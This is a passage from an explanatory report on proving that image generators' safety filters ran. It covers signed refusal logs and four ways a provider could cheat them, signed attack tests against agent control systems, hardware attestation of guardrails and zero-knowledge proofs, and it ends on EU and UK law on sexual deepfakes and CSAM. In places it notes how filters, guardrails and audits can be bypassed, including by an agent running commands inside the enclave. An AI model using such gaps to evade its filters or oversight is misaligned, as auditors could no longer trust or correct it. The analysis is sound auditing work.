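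The order matters because a provider that logged requests only after checking them could leave out any whose results it disliked. But the ATTEMPT restricts the provider only once someone else holds proof of it. For a basic system, Kamimura suggests sending records to the transparency service once a day. Until a record is sent, the provider knows the outcome and still has the only copy of the ATTEMPT.

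Kamimura's central rule is the completeness invariant, which requires every logged ATTEMPT to have exactly one logged outcome. If a provider logs 1,000 attempts, 940 generations, 55 denials and 5 errors, the totals balance:

1,000 = 940 + 55 + 5

An auditor also has to match the identifiers, because the transparency service doesn't. If one attempt had both a DENY and a GENERATE and another had no outcome, the totals would still balance, even though both attempts broke the rule.

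The 55 denials don't measure how well the filters work, because the log doesn't show how many of the 940 generated pictures were forbidden. They also don't show which part of the system refused. Kamimura defines a refusal as any decision by the AI system to decline a request, which covers both model refusals and filter blocks. A DENY can include a risk category and a score, but the draft has no standard field for the part of the system that refused or for the filter's version, though a provider could add both as extra fields. If the model drew something milder than the user had asked for, the log would presumably record a GENERATE, as it would for any other picture.

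### Four ways to cheat

Suppose that one of the 940 pictures was forbidden and somebody wants to hide it. The table shows four ways to do this.

| Cheat | What the log shows | Do the totals balance? | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider leaves out the outcome | 1,000 attempts, 939 generations, 55 denials, 5 errors | No | The completeness invariant |
| The provider deletes the attempt and its outcome | 999 attempts, 939 generations, 55 denials, 5 errors | Yes | An earlier receipt or root, if the provider had registered the records |
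| The provider never logs the request | 999 attempts, 939 generations, 55 denials, 5 errors | Yes | Only evidence from outside the log |
| The transparency service shows different people different versions | 1,000 attempts in each version | Yes | Comparing the signed roots |

A missing outcome is easy to find but isn't proof of cheating, because a request may still be waiting for human review. Kamimura therefore recommends that providers document how long outcomes normally take. Without a time limit, a provider could describe an embarrassing request as pending for months.

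Checking that every attempt has one outcome can't detect the second cheat, because when a provider deletes an attempt together with its outcome, the remaining records still pass. Kamimura acknowledges this in the draft. To detect the deletion, an auditor would need an earlier root that covers the deleted records, a receipt for one of them, or a signed count of the records in that batch. These exist only if the provider registered the records before deciding to delete them.

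If the provider never logs a request, the log is identical to one from which the pair has been deleted, but no earlier root contradicts it. This is the scheme's most serious weakness. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), which applies receipts to tests of AI agents, acknowledges that no receipt system can detect events that never reach the witness. *Mandato* (2026), another system for logging agents' actions, is meant to let auditors verify completeness without trusting the operator, but they can only verify that no record the operator made is missing. Hardware attestation can help show which logging software ran, but Kamimura notes that it doesn't by itself establish that every request passed through that software.

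Outside evidence can sometimes expose an unlogged request. A GENERATE record can include a hash of the picture, so an investigator who obtained the original file could search the log for its hash. This works only if the provider uses that optional field and nobody has compressed or resized the file.

A receipt that the user keeps would be stronger evidence. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a signed receipt that a client can use to demand the matching record from the operator. Kamimura's draft only recommends that the provider keep its receipts. If the provider also had to give each user a receipt for the ATTEMPT before the safety check, users could see at once if the provider hadn't logged their request.

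In the fourth cheat, the transparency service might show a regulator a log where the request ended in a DENY, and show the user one where it ended in a GENERATE. Both versions would have valid signatures and balanced totals. If the regulator and the user compared the signed roots for logs of the same length, the mismatch would prove that the service had cheated. Kamimura suggests that auditors exchange roots, or that providers register records with several services or anchor them in a public ledger. These measures help only if someone makes the comparison. A provider that ran its own transparency service would control both the records and the log.

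A provider could also log a delivered picture as a DENY, or send itself thousands of bad requests to inflate its refusal count. These records would satisfy the invariant and get genuine receipts. Only the person who received the picture could contradict the false DENY, and an auditor might never learn that the extra requests came from the provider.

### Records lost by accident

Records can also disappear when nobody tampers with them. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a system that decides whether AI agents may take certain actions and writes each decision to a hash chain. In one experiment, Shaw set the database to confirm each record before saving it to disk, then crashed it. Over five runs, the log lost seven decisions that the system had already sent to its clients. Every chain still passed its checks because the missing records had been at the end. Shaw found the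 losses by comparing the log with a separate list of what each client had been told.

The log was complete when the database saved each record to disk before the system answered. Shaw made 155,946 requests in 70 runs, most with a deliberate fault such as a crash or a full disk, and found that every decision the system delivered had a record. If the system couldn't save a record, it returned an error instead of a decision. A provider that logs refusals needs a similar rule for outages. If it keeps generating pictures while the log is down, some requests will have no record, and an auditor can't tell whether the outage caused the gap or the provider left those records out deliberately.

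The faults also left records of decisions that never reached the client, or reached it too late to use. About 3.6% of all decisions arrived after the client's two-second deadline. Similarly, a GENERATE record is evidence that the system made a picture, but not that the user received it.

Saving every record before answering slows the log down. On Beshane's test computer, a system that didn't wait for the disk handled about 27,000 requests a second, with a typical delay of 0.14 milliseconds. When it waited, it handled about 242 a second, with a delay of 16 milliseconds. Nobody would notice that delay while waiting for a picture, but the lower capacity could be a problem. OpenAI's 4 billion images a week are about 6,600 a second. If each image came from a separate request with two records, OpenAI would have to save at least 13,200 records a second, which would take about 55 logs of that speed.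 A large company could run that many or save records in batches, so cost isn't a strong reason to reject the idea.

### The draft's standing

SCITT is a published IETF standard, but Kamimura's refusal scheme is an individual Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit. No IETF working group has adopted the draft, and it will expire in April 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

Kamimura reports no known external implementation of the scheme. The VeritasChain Standards Organization, Kamimura's organisation, has published a proof of concept but hasn't assessed it against the record definitions in the draft. No regulator, court or auditor has accepted an "evidence pack", the scheme's bundle of records and receipts, in any proceeding. Kamimura also notes that a logged refusal shows only that the provider claimed to refuse and when, not that the refusal was correct.

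The previous version of the draft said that recording an ATTEMPT first "prevents" selective logging. In the October version, Kamimura describes only what the rule makes detectable and has removed wording that could suggest a guarantee or compliance with the law.

The VeritasChain Standards Organization is less restrained in its promotion. After the Grok case, it presented CAP-SRP, its companion specification for recording refusals, as the solution to a "fundamentally broken" system of trusting AI companies. Another promotional article, *Why We Need Cryptographic Proof of What AI Refused to Generate*, promises a cryptographic receipt for every generation attempt. The draft can't ensure this, because an attempt gets a receipt only if the provider registers it. Kamimura's organisation has an interest in the scheme's success. This doesn't make the design wrong, but the case for it still comes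 mainly from the people promoting it.

More than one organisation is interested in logs that outsiders can check, though most of the work concerns AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes auditability among its principles for agents and recommends protecting logs against tampering. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed an IETF session on the subject in May, and *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) followed with a draft design in September. According to Shaw, the effort has not yet become a working group. Any resulting standard might be useful for image services, but it would still need a way to record refused pictures.

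### A signed record of test attacks

Another Internet-Draft, *Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026), proposes recording tests instead of real traffic. The operator of a system for controlling AI agents would regularly attack it with a published set of tests, running each test on a fresh, isolated copy of the system. The operator would then sign a report containing the attack, the system's exact refusal message and every event that the copy recorded.

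The report also lists the events that a successful attack would have caused. For example, if an attacker tries to change a rule without permission, an event confirming the change must not appear. A verifier checks the signatures, searches for the forbidden events and recounts the refusals. A report of a failed test can still be valid, so a reader must check separately whether the system refused every attack.

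Sabey adds a seed to each test so that an operator can't present the same successful run as new every week. The seed is a number that determines the identifiers and part of the order of events. A verifier can recalculate both from the seed, so an old record won't match a new seed, although the attacks stay the same. The draft recommends deriving each seed from the previous report, which links the reports in a sequence.

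The operator still runs the tests and signs the results itself. The current format also doesn't show that the tested copy is the one customers use, so an operator could test a strict version and deploy a loose one. Sabey acknowledges both limits and suggests independent testers and proof of which software is deployed as later improvements.

Sabey's format would need changes for image filters, since a forbidden picture isn't an event in an agent's log. But its tests define in advance what the system should refuse, so a verifier can tell whether a refusal was right. Kamimura's scheme covers real requests but doesn't establish whether the system should have refused them. A provider could use both, but the results would still depend on its honesty about which requests it logged and which system it tested.

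### What outside test requests could add

Outsiders could check for unlogged requests by sending some of their own. The calculation that follows is an inference from how such logs work and doesn't come from either draft. A tester would send requests through ordinary accounts, record the exact wording, time and result of each, and later ask the provider for the matching records and receipts. Shaw's comparison worked in much the same way, but Shaw could check every request.

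If a share *u* of requests goes unlogged at random, the chance that *n* test requests include at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − *u*)^*n*

If 1% of requests are unlogged, 300 tests have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one gap. The same chance requires about 3,000 tests if 0.1% of requests are unlogged, and about 30,000 if 0.01% are.

If the provider produces all 300 records, the tester can be fairly confident that less than 1% of requests go unlogged. On a service with 10 million requests a day, that could still mean almost 100,000 unlogged requests daily.

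The tests also have to resemble the requests that the provider might leave out. If a single outage left 1% of a month's requests out of the log, it would have lasted about seven hours, assuming steady traffic, and 300 tests sent on one afternoon would probably miss it. If the provider hid only requests that had produced forbidden pictures, 300 harmless tests would find no gaps.

A tester could send borderline requests instead. In OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, about 0.9% of the prompts designed to break its policy led to a forbidden picture that both layers missed. At that rate, a tester who sent 300 such requests would have about a 93% chance of getting at least one forbidden picture to look up in the log. The tester would also know if the provider had recorded a delivered picture as a DENY. Such tests would be illegal in most places for CSAM, so the log would be hardest to check for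 that material.

The test fails if the provider recognises the test requests and makes sure to log them. New accounts, a shared payment card or prompts from a well-known test set could reveal them. If the provider recognised half of the 300 requests, the chance of finding a gap would fall from 95% to 78%. If it recognised them all, the chance would be zero. Borderline requests are especially easy to notice, and the provider may suspend the test accounts before the test is over.

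Giving receipts to all users would make this kind of cheating much riskier. The provider couldn't know which users might later check the log, so it would have to treat every request as a possible test. Most people would never check, but a researcher could ask a few thousand volunteers to submit their receipts.

### Prompt hashes, privacy and retention

A log of refused requests could become a collection of abusive material. Kamimura therefore requires the log to store prompts and uploaded pictures only as hashes. Any written reason for a refusal shouldn't quote the request.

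A hash conceals a prompt only if nobody can guess the prompt. Suppose somebody obtains the log and wants to know which public figures people have tried to undress. They could combine 10,000 names with 1,000 common phrasings, hash all 10 million combinations and look for matches. An ordinary computer could do this in less than a minute. Beshane points out that hashes in general don't keep a value secret if it has few likely possibilities.

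Kamimura suggests restricting access to the log, limiting how fast people can query it and deleting records after a time. These measures don't help once somebody has copied the hashes. A stronger defence, which the draft doesn't require, is to add a long random number to each prompt before hashing it and keep the number outside the log. An attacker would then have to guess both the prompt and the number. The provider could reveal the number to an auditor or include it in the user's receipt, and deleting it later would make the hash practically useless for identifying the prompt.

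The hashes also limit what an auditor can learn. An auditor who receives 55 DENY records can't read the requests, and so can't tell whether one came from a nurse who wanted a medical drawing. To judge the refusals, the auditor would have to get the prompts from the users or send new ones.

Other fields can reveal a lot about a person even without the prompt. Every record has a time, and the draft also allows a scrambled user identifier, a session number and a risk category. If somebody linked the identifier to a name, the log could show that this person received several refusals for suspected child abuse material late one night. Some of these refusals might be false alarms, and an append-only log makes their records hard to remove. The draft also has no record type for a successful appeal. If the provider added a GENERATE after the original DENY, the attempt would have two outcomes, which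 would break the invariant.

For these reasons, a fully public log would be a poor choice. *VCT* (2026), a system for verifiable transcripts of chatbot conversations, keeps users' records out of any single global log because the conversations are private. Under SCITT, a transparency service can keep only the hash of each record, while the provider keeps the record itself and shows it to authorised auditors. Kamimura recommends storing users' identities separately and encrypting personal data, so that the provider can make the data unreadable by destroying the key. Even receipts can disclose information, since some proofs reveal how many entries a log holds, as Steele and colleagues note. If a service logged only one provider's requests, with two records per request, anyone with a receipt could estimate how many requests the provider had received.

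Kamimura suggests keeping records for at least six months in a basic system, two years where the law requires records, and five years where the provider wants the strongest evidence. The strictest version also registers records within seconds and with more than one transparency service. The draft does not require any of these measures.

Six months could be too short for an investigation. Virginia and Oregon sued over Grok more than ten months after the flood of images in January 2026. By then, a provider following the basic suggestion could have deleted its records. Keeping them for five years would give investigators more time, but would also expose sensitive data to leaks and guessing for longer. A provider could delete the records sooner and keep only the hashes for five years, but investigators would then have proof that the records had existed without being able to read them.

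## Can a provider prove that a filter ran?

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving which model answered a request, rejects signed receipts as evidence because a provider can sign a false log entry.

Two techniques give more direct evidence of what was computed. Special hardware can sign a statement about the program it is running, or the provider can supply a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular result. Researchers have tested both mainly on text.

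### How attestation works

A trusted execution environment is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the owner's operating system. Phones use one to protect biometric logins, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing". The hardware can produce an attestation, a signed statement about what ran inside. Attesting that a filter ran takes five steps.

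1. The provider publishes the code of a program *f*, which contains the filter and passes every request and response through it.
2. The hardware loads the program and calculates its hash, called the measurement *m*. Changing a single line of the program changes *m*.
3. The program receives a request *x*, produces a response *r* and hashes the two together: *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*).
4. The hardware signs *m* and *d* with a key that the provider can't extract.
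5. The user checks the signature with the hardware maker's public key, calculates *m* from the published code, and calculates *d* from the request and response.

If everything matches, the published program handled this request and gave this response. The provider can load private material, such as its own instructions to the model, after the measurement. This keeps the material secret, but it also means the attestation doesn't identify it.

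### The Proof-of-Guardrail experiment

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to AI agents. It addresses the risk that developers advertise an open-source guardrail but skip, alter or misconfigure it, through negligence or on purpose. The proof must not reveal the developer's agent. It isn't meant to hide users' messages from the developer, who usually passes them to the agent anyway.

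They ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a trusted execution environment. The agent could reach a language model only through a small server inside the enclave, which applied the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and outputs. One guardrail was Llama Guard 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter safety classifier. The other, Loki, checks factual claims by searching the web.

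To test the proofs, Jin and colleagues changed a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a random byte of the attestation 100 times and the response shown to the user 100 times. Verification detected all 210 changes. The cryptography should detect such changes, so the test mainly confirms that the software applies it correctly. The test didn't include attacks on the hardware or attempts to get around the program.

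Running inside the enclave added 25% to 38% to the time each task took.

| Task | Ordinary computer | Enclave | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Response to a chat message | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Response to a factual question | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |
| Producing the attestation | – | 98 ms | – |
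| Checking the attestation | – | 5 ms | – |

The delays came from encryption and the relays that connect an enclave to the network. The percentages are rough because response times varied a lot between messages.

The enclave also needed a larger computer, because everything the guardrail needs has to fit in memory. It cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or about $138 for 30 days instead of $7.50. That is 18.5 times as much, partly because the agent could otherwise run on a tiny machine. A company that already rents large machines would probably see a much smaller increase.

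### Valid proofs for harmful responses

In the same study, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe items, and only 59% of the items it flagged were unsafe. Each unsafe item it missed could still come with a valid attestation, as could every unsafe item passed by a filter that caught nothing. Jin and colleagues write that proof-of-guardrail "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety".

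Users need the guardrail's published code to calculate the measurement, but a dishonest developer can test harmful responses against the same code until some get through. Jin and colleagues recommend that users demand proof for guardrails that researchers have tested thoroughly, since few users will assess a guardrail themselves.

An attested test score would make a proof of execution more useful. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to produce such a score. An auditor loads a test into an enclave, and the model's owner loads the model. Both send their files encrypted, so neither can read the other's. The enclave runs the test and publishes the overall score in a transparency log, together with hashes of the model and the test. When somebody later uses the model, another enclave checks that its hash matches the tested model's and stops if it doesn't.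 The attestation for each response links the model, its score, the prompt and the response.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a language model of 8 billion parameters, which they had to compress to fit in the enclave's memory. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a GPU, the type of processor that normally runs AI models. The enclave had only an ordinary processor, which made the work about 22 times as expensive, and the enclave itself roughly doubled that. They expect that an enclave with a GPU could reduce the difference to about fivefold.

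The method could be especially useful for CSAM classifiers, although the prototype tested only a language model. An organisation that may lawfully hold abuse images could load them into the enclave, and a company could load its secret classifier. The public would learn the classifier's recall without either side handing over its files. Later attestations could show that the company was still using the tested classifier.

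### What users still have to trust

Attestation moves some of the user's trust from the provider to the company that makes the hardware or runs the cloud. In the Proof-of-Guardrail experiment, users had to trust Amazon to measure the program correctly and protect the signing keys. Schnabl and colleagues cite several kinds of attack on such hardware, including side channels, which reveal secrets through clues such as timing. Users can reject attestations from versions with known flaws, but this doesn't protect them from undiscovered ones.

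The program may also depend on services outside the enclave. Jin and colleagues' program sent the text to Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, a commercial service that passes requests to AI models, instead of running the classifier inside the enclave. The attestation therefore covered the code that sent the request but not the classifier. If the service had substituted a weaker classifier, the measurement would have stayed the same. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes a way to protect such relays with attestation, and proves by computer that nobody can interfere between the check and the use of the connection. But the proof assumes that the services at the other end are honest, and it leaves out side channels.

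The program that contains the filter may have a flaw. An agent that can run commands inside the enclave might be able to bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only written instructions, not executable code, to the measured program.

*KNOX* (2026) extends attestation by signing the policy, each model call, each decision and each stop. It signs the policy together with the prompt and regulations it derived the policy from, so nobody can later substitute a more permissive one. A signed stop would be strong evidence that a filter had activated, because it would show that a known program had halted a particular run.

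A provider can still run a second, unfiltered copy of the service. Each attestation covers one response, and a response without one could have come from any system. In Jin and colleagues' demonstration on the messaging app Telegram, the agent supplied attestations when users asked for them or when it chose to offer them. These attestations didn't cover the user's message, so a user could prove that the agent had written "No" but not what question it was answering.

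Somebody who wants a forbidden picture, unlike somebody who wants financial advice, has no reason to demand proof that a filter ran, so another party would have to require it. For instance, a social network could accept pictures from a generator only if they came with a valid attestation.

### What changes for images

An extra 98 milliseconds would hardly matter to someone waiting for a picture. Image models need GPUs, however. Schnabl and colleagues' language model ran at about two tokens a second in Nitro Enclaves, compared with 202 on a GPU. Some newer GPUs support trusted execution. Song cites measurements on one, Nvidia's H100, in which this protection reduced output by 2.9% when the GPU handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handled one. Schnabl and colleagues said that in 2025 the protection couldn't extend across several GPUs, which would rule out the largest models.

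A provider might need to protect only the image filter, not the generator. It could run the filter in the enclave, give it each finished picture, and attest to the picture's hash and the filter's verdict. Some current filters are small enough to run on a single GPU. The attestation would prove that the picture had passed that filter, whichever model made it.

For an edit, the program would have to hash the uploaded photograph, the instruction and the result together. An attestation that covered only the result wouldn't show that the filter checked the photograph and the instruction as a pair.

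Cropping or resizing a picture also breaks the link to its attestation, because the link depends on an exact hash. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) discusses the same problem with photographs signed by cameras. A social network that compresses uploads would have to check the attestation before compressing them. Invisible watermarks and perceptual hashes can survive such changes.

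An attestation for a blocked request is even harder to check when the request contains an illegal upload, such as a CSAM file. An outsider needs the original request to check the attestation, and hardly anybody may legally possess such a file.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on trusted hardware. The provider, called the prover, convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, write the basic statement as:

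*f*_θ(*x*) − *ŷ* = 0

Here *x* is the input, *ŷ* is the claimed result and θ is the model's secret weights. For a filter, *x* could be a picture and *ŷ* its claimed score. The equation holds only if the model gives that picture that score.

The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, which prevents it from changing them later without revealing them to anyone else. It then runs the model and proves that it computed every step correctly. Random checks let the verifier detect errors without repeating the computation. Suppose that one step multiplies the matrices *A* and *B*, and the provider claims that the result is *C*. The verifier can choose a random vector *v* and compare *A*(*Bv*) with *Cv*, which takes far less work than multiplying the matrices. If *C* is wrong anywhere, the two results will almost certainly differ. Proof systems apply related checks to a whole model. They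 usually derive the random numbers from a hash of what the provider has already committed to, so the provider can't choose numbers that would hide an error.

The input can also be kept secret. A provider could in principle prove, without showing the picture to anyone, that a picture with a certain hash scored above the threshold. An auditor could then check, without receiving a suspected CSAM file, that the filter had flagged it.

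Peng and colleagues rate zero-knowledge proofs as strong for verifying results and trusted hardware as limited, but they also rate the computational overhead of the proofs as much higher. That overhead has fallen quickly. This table uses figures that Solberg (2026) compiled in *Sable* for several systems that prove the output of language models.

| System | Parameters in the model | Proving time | Are the weights hidden? |
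|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | 124 million | 22 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| Sable | 32.5 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, with about 16 billion used per token | 223 seconds for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | Yes |

The systems ran on different hardware and proved somewhat different things. Sable, for example, proves every token of a reply, while FlashProve by default proves only one token per request. Proving still takes far longer than running the model; a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so it suits open-weight models better than a secret CSAM classifier.

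In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which is meant to let users check that a routing service or an attacker hasn't substituted another model. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that a proof is about 18.8 MB and takes 17 seconds to check. The overhead was 72 to 94 times what running the model normally takes. Preparing the commitment takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. At OpenAI's volume of 4 billion images a week, a service would reach that limit in about 40 minutes. Anthropic's team used a computer to prove the protocol secure, but doesn't promise that the software matches the protocol exactly.

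Both systems prove that a whole-number version of the model ran, because ordinary AI arithmetic can give slightly different results on different hardware. This version can behave differently from the original. Sable's version of a 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. A converted filter might give different verdicts on pictures near its threshold, so the provider would have to test the converted version and use it.

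An image filter would be much cheaper to prove than a large chatbot. At Sable's speed, a filter with 3 billion parameters that represented each picture as 1,000 tokens would need about two seconds of proving time per picture and cost roughly 0.14 cents. Proving every verdict on 4 billion images a week would keep nearly 14,000 GPUs busy and cost almost $6 million a week. These figures are rough extrapolations from text models, and the real cost would probably be higher because fixed overhead is a larger share of a small proof and Sable doesn't hide the weights, which would add work.

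### FlashProve-Next and proof by sampling

FlashProve-Next, Song's work and separate from Anthropic's, avoids the whole-number version by proving only parts of the normal computation. The provider runs its usual model, records the intermediate values and commits to them. Random numbers then determine which parts it must prove. If half of the computation is wrong, the chance that 105 random samples all miss the errors is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. Even with 2⁶⁴ attempts at a favourable selection, a provider would have less than one chance in a trillion of success.

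FlashProve-Next's default tolerance is 0.5, so a provider could skip just under half of the computation for every response and still pass. Song chose that value to catch large substitutions, such as the use of a cheaper model. Reducing the tolerance to 0.1 would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation.

This tolerance could be a serious weakness for filters. Anthropic's latest text filters add only about 1% to the computation, so if one commitment covered both the model and such a filter, the provider could skip the filter and stay far below the limit. The filter would therefore need its own commitment. The first version of FlashProve-Next leaves out external classifiers, although Song says separate commitments could cover them.

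Its largest complete tests used small language models. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, producing a proof took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long as producing the response, and checking the proof took 11 seconds. For a 4-billion-parameter model, producing a proof took 273 seconds, but this was a development test with only 6 samples instead of 153.

Song proposes reducing the computation by proving only about 1% of responses. The provider must commit to every response before it learns which ones an auditor will choose. If the proofs covered the filter and the provider skipped it for 300 responses, the auditor would have about a 95% chance of selecting at least one of them. For the image filter in the earlier estimate, proving 1% of verdicts would need about 140 GPUs instead of 14,000. But the auditor can select only from responses that the provider has committed to, so this check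 would also miss unlogged requests.

### Comparing the kinds of evidence

An outside test can measure how many forbidden pictures get through a filter, but only for the tester's own requests. Attestations and zero-knowledge proofs can show that the filter ran on everyone's requests. They don't measure its accuracy, so a regulator would learn more from an attestation and a published test score for the same filter than from either alone.

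| Evidence | What it establishes | What a checker has to trust | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed log | The provider recorded this outcome and hasn't changed the record since others received proof of it | The provider, for the truth of each record | Whether a filter ran, and whether some requests went unlogged |
| Attestation | A known program, including its filter, handled this request and gave this response | The hardware maker, the program's code and any outside services it uses | How accurate the filter is, and whether an unfiltered route exists |
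| Zero-knowledge proof | A committed model gave this result for this input | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof | How accurate the filter is, whether the provider obeyed the result, and whether an unfiltered route exists |
| Outside test | How often the whole system produced forbidden material from the tester's requests | The tester's choice of requests and judgement of the results | Which safeguard acted, and how the system treats other users |

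## What does the law require providers to prevent, test and show?

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned image generators that make sexual deepfakes or CSAM, unless the provider has taken adequate steps to prevent this. UK and US law focuses more on the people who make or share such images and on the platforms that host them. None of the three jurisdictions requires the operator of an ordinary image generator to log every request its filter blocks.

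### The EU ban

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, to ban companies from putting two kinds of AI system on the EU market or into service. The first kind makes or alters realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The second makes or alters child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

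Almost any capable image model could produce this material without safeguards, so the regulation limits the ban on providers to two situations. In the first, the system is intended to produce the material, as with a nudification app. In the second, the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Those safeguards must reliably prevent the outcome and correct any observed or reported misuse.

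A general image generator with adequate safeguards is therefore outside the ban, even if a forbidden picture occasionally gets through. But correcting misuse is part of the test, so a provider can't install a good filter and then ignore complaints.

Recital 12 of the regulation explains what "adequate" means. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but aren't binding. This one lists content classification and filtering among the possible measures, along with cleaning training data, refusal training and abuse detection. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden material, including when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways.

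The recital sets no maximum failure rate. A provider could rely on a test like OpenAI's, in which one of its new models showed a forbidden picture for about one in 193 sexual prompts. A regulator might reply that the test gave no separate result for edits of real people, which the ban targets. A provider would have trouble arguing that its safeguards were reliable if its system complied with three-quarters of requests for sexualised edits, as Grok did in Reuters' tests.

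The European Commission published more detailed draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and invited comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

For open-weight models, much will depend on what counts as a significant technical modification. Turning off Stable Diffusion's optional safety checker takes a small change to the code, so a regulator could reasonably decide that a checker like this isn't enough by itself. Training a model further on new pictures looks more like a significant modification, but the regulation doesn't settle whether it is one. Recital 12 says that corrective measures should be reasonable for the way a developer releases a system, and mentions open-source releases. This helps developers who can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

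### What the ban leaves out

Many of the Grok images from January 2026 would probably have been lawful under the new ban. Recital 12 excludes realistic pictures of partly nude people if they don't reveal intimate parts or show sexually explicit activity. An edit that puts a clothed woman in an ordinary bikini does neither. The CSAM ban takes its definition from a 2011 directive, which also requires sexually explicit conduct or a depiction of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes. A filter policy that matched the ban exactly would therefore allow many pictures that the people in them would find degrading.

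The adult ban also doesn't cover editing an existing intimate picture, such as brightening a nude photograph, if the edit doesn't expose more of the body or change the sexual activity shown. A filter that follows this rule has to compare the original with the edited picture.

The regulation deals with consent more directly than a classifier can. Under recital 12, a company that offers a tool for making intimate images of real people should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) asked for a broader rule in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus*, with a mandatory consent request whenever a system depicts a real person. That rule would also have covered harmless portraits, and a general image service would have had to work out which faces belonged to real people.

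The ban on use applies only to a "deployer" who uses a system to make the forbidden material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) is therefore probably too broad in saying that the ban covers anyone who uses an app this way. National criminal law would apply instead to a teenager who undresses a classmate's photograph at home. A 2024 directive gives EU countries until June 2027 to criminalise making and then publishing sexual deepfakes without consent.

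The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The 85 nudification sites that Indicator studied might together earn up to $36 million a year, or about $420,000 each. If an average site's operator had no other business, its maximum fine would be about $30,000, far less than it would lose if it were forced off the market.

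National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement, and people can complain to them or go to court. The Commission has also used the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they have done to limit the spread of nudification apps on their services. The Act lets it put pressure on distributors even when it can't find an app's operator.

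European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, accepts that the harms are real but objects to how lawmakers added the bans. Its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) calls the bans rushed and says the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing prohibited practices. It also points out that companies can still export systems that are illegal in the EU.

### Logging and marking under the AI Act

The AI Act's logging rules apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, and its provider must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Organisations that use the system have a similar duty to keep logs.

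Under the European Parliament and Council's new timetable, these rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with certain listed uses, such as recruitment, marking exams, credit scoring and policing. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Neither list includes ordinary image generation. An image generator could be covered if it were built into a medical device, for instance, but the rules require records of events that help identify risks and monitor the system, and don't specify a record of every filter verdict.

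Providers of image generators must put a machine-readable mark on the output to show that AI made or altered it. The rule has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, when the AI Office and national authorities started enforcing it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of older systems had until 2 December. The marks could help investigators recognise generated pictures, provided nobody has removed the marks, but a blocked request produces no picture to mark.

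Developers of the largest general-purpose models must also report serious incidents and carry out adversarial testing, which means trying to make a model misbehave. This produces records about the model but not a log of everyday refusals.

The AI Office can still demand a filter log if one exists. For systems under its supervision, it can order a company to give it access, explain how a system works and keep relevant data and documents. These systems include those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI inside very large platforms.

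### The United Kingdom

The Online Safety Act 2023 covers search engines, sites that publish their own pornography, and services where users can share material with each other. It covered Grok's public account because the account posted on X, a social network. The Act may not cover a chatbot that only talks to one user at a time, doesn't search the web and can't produce pornography.

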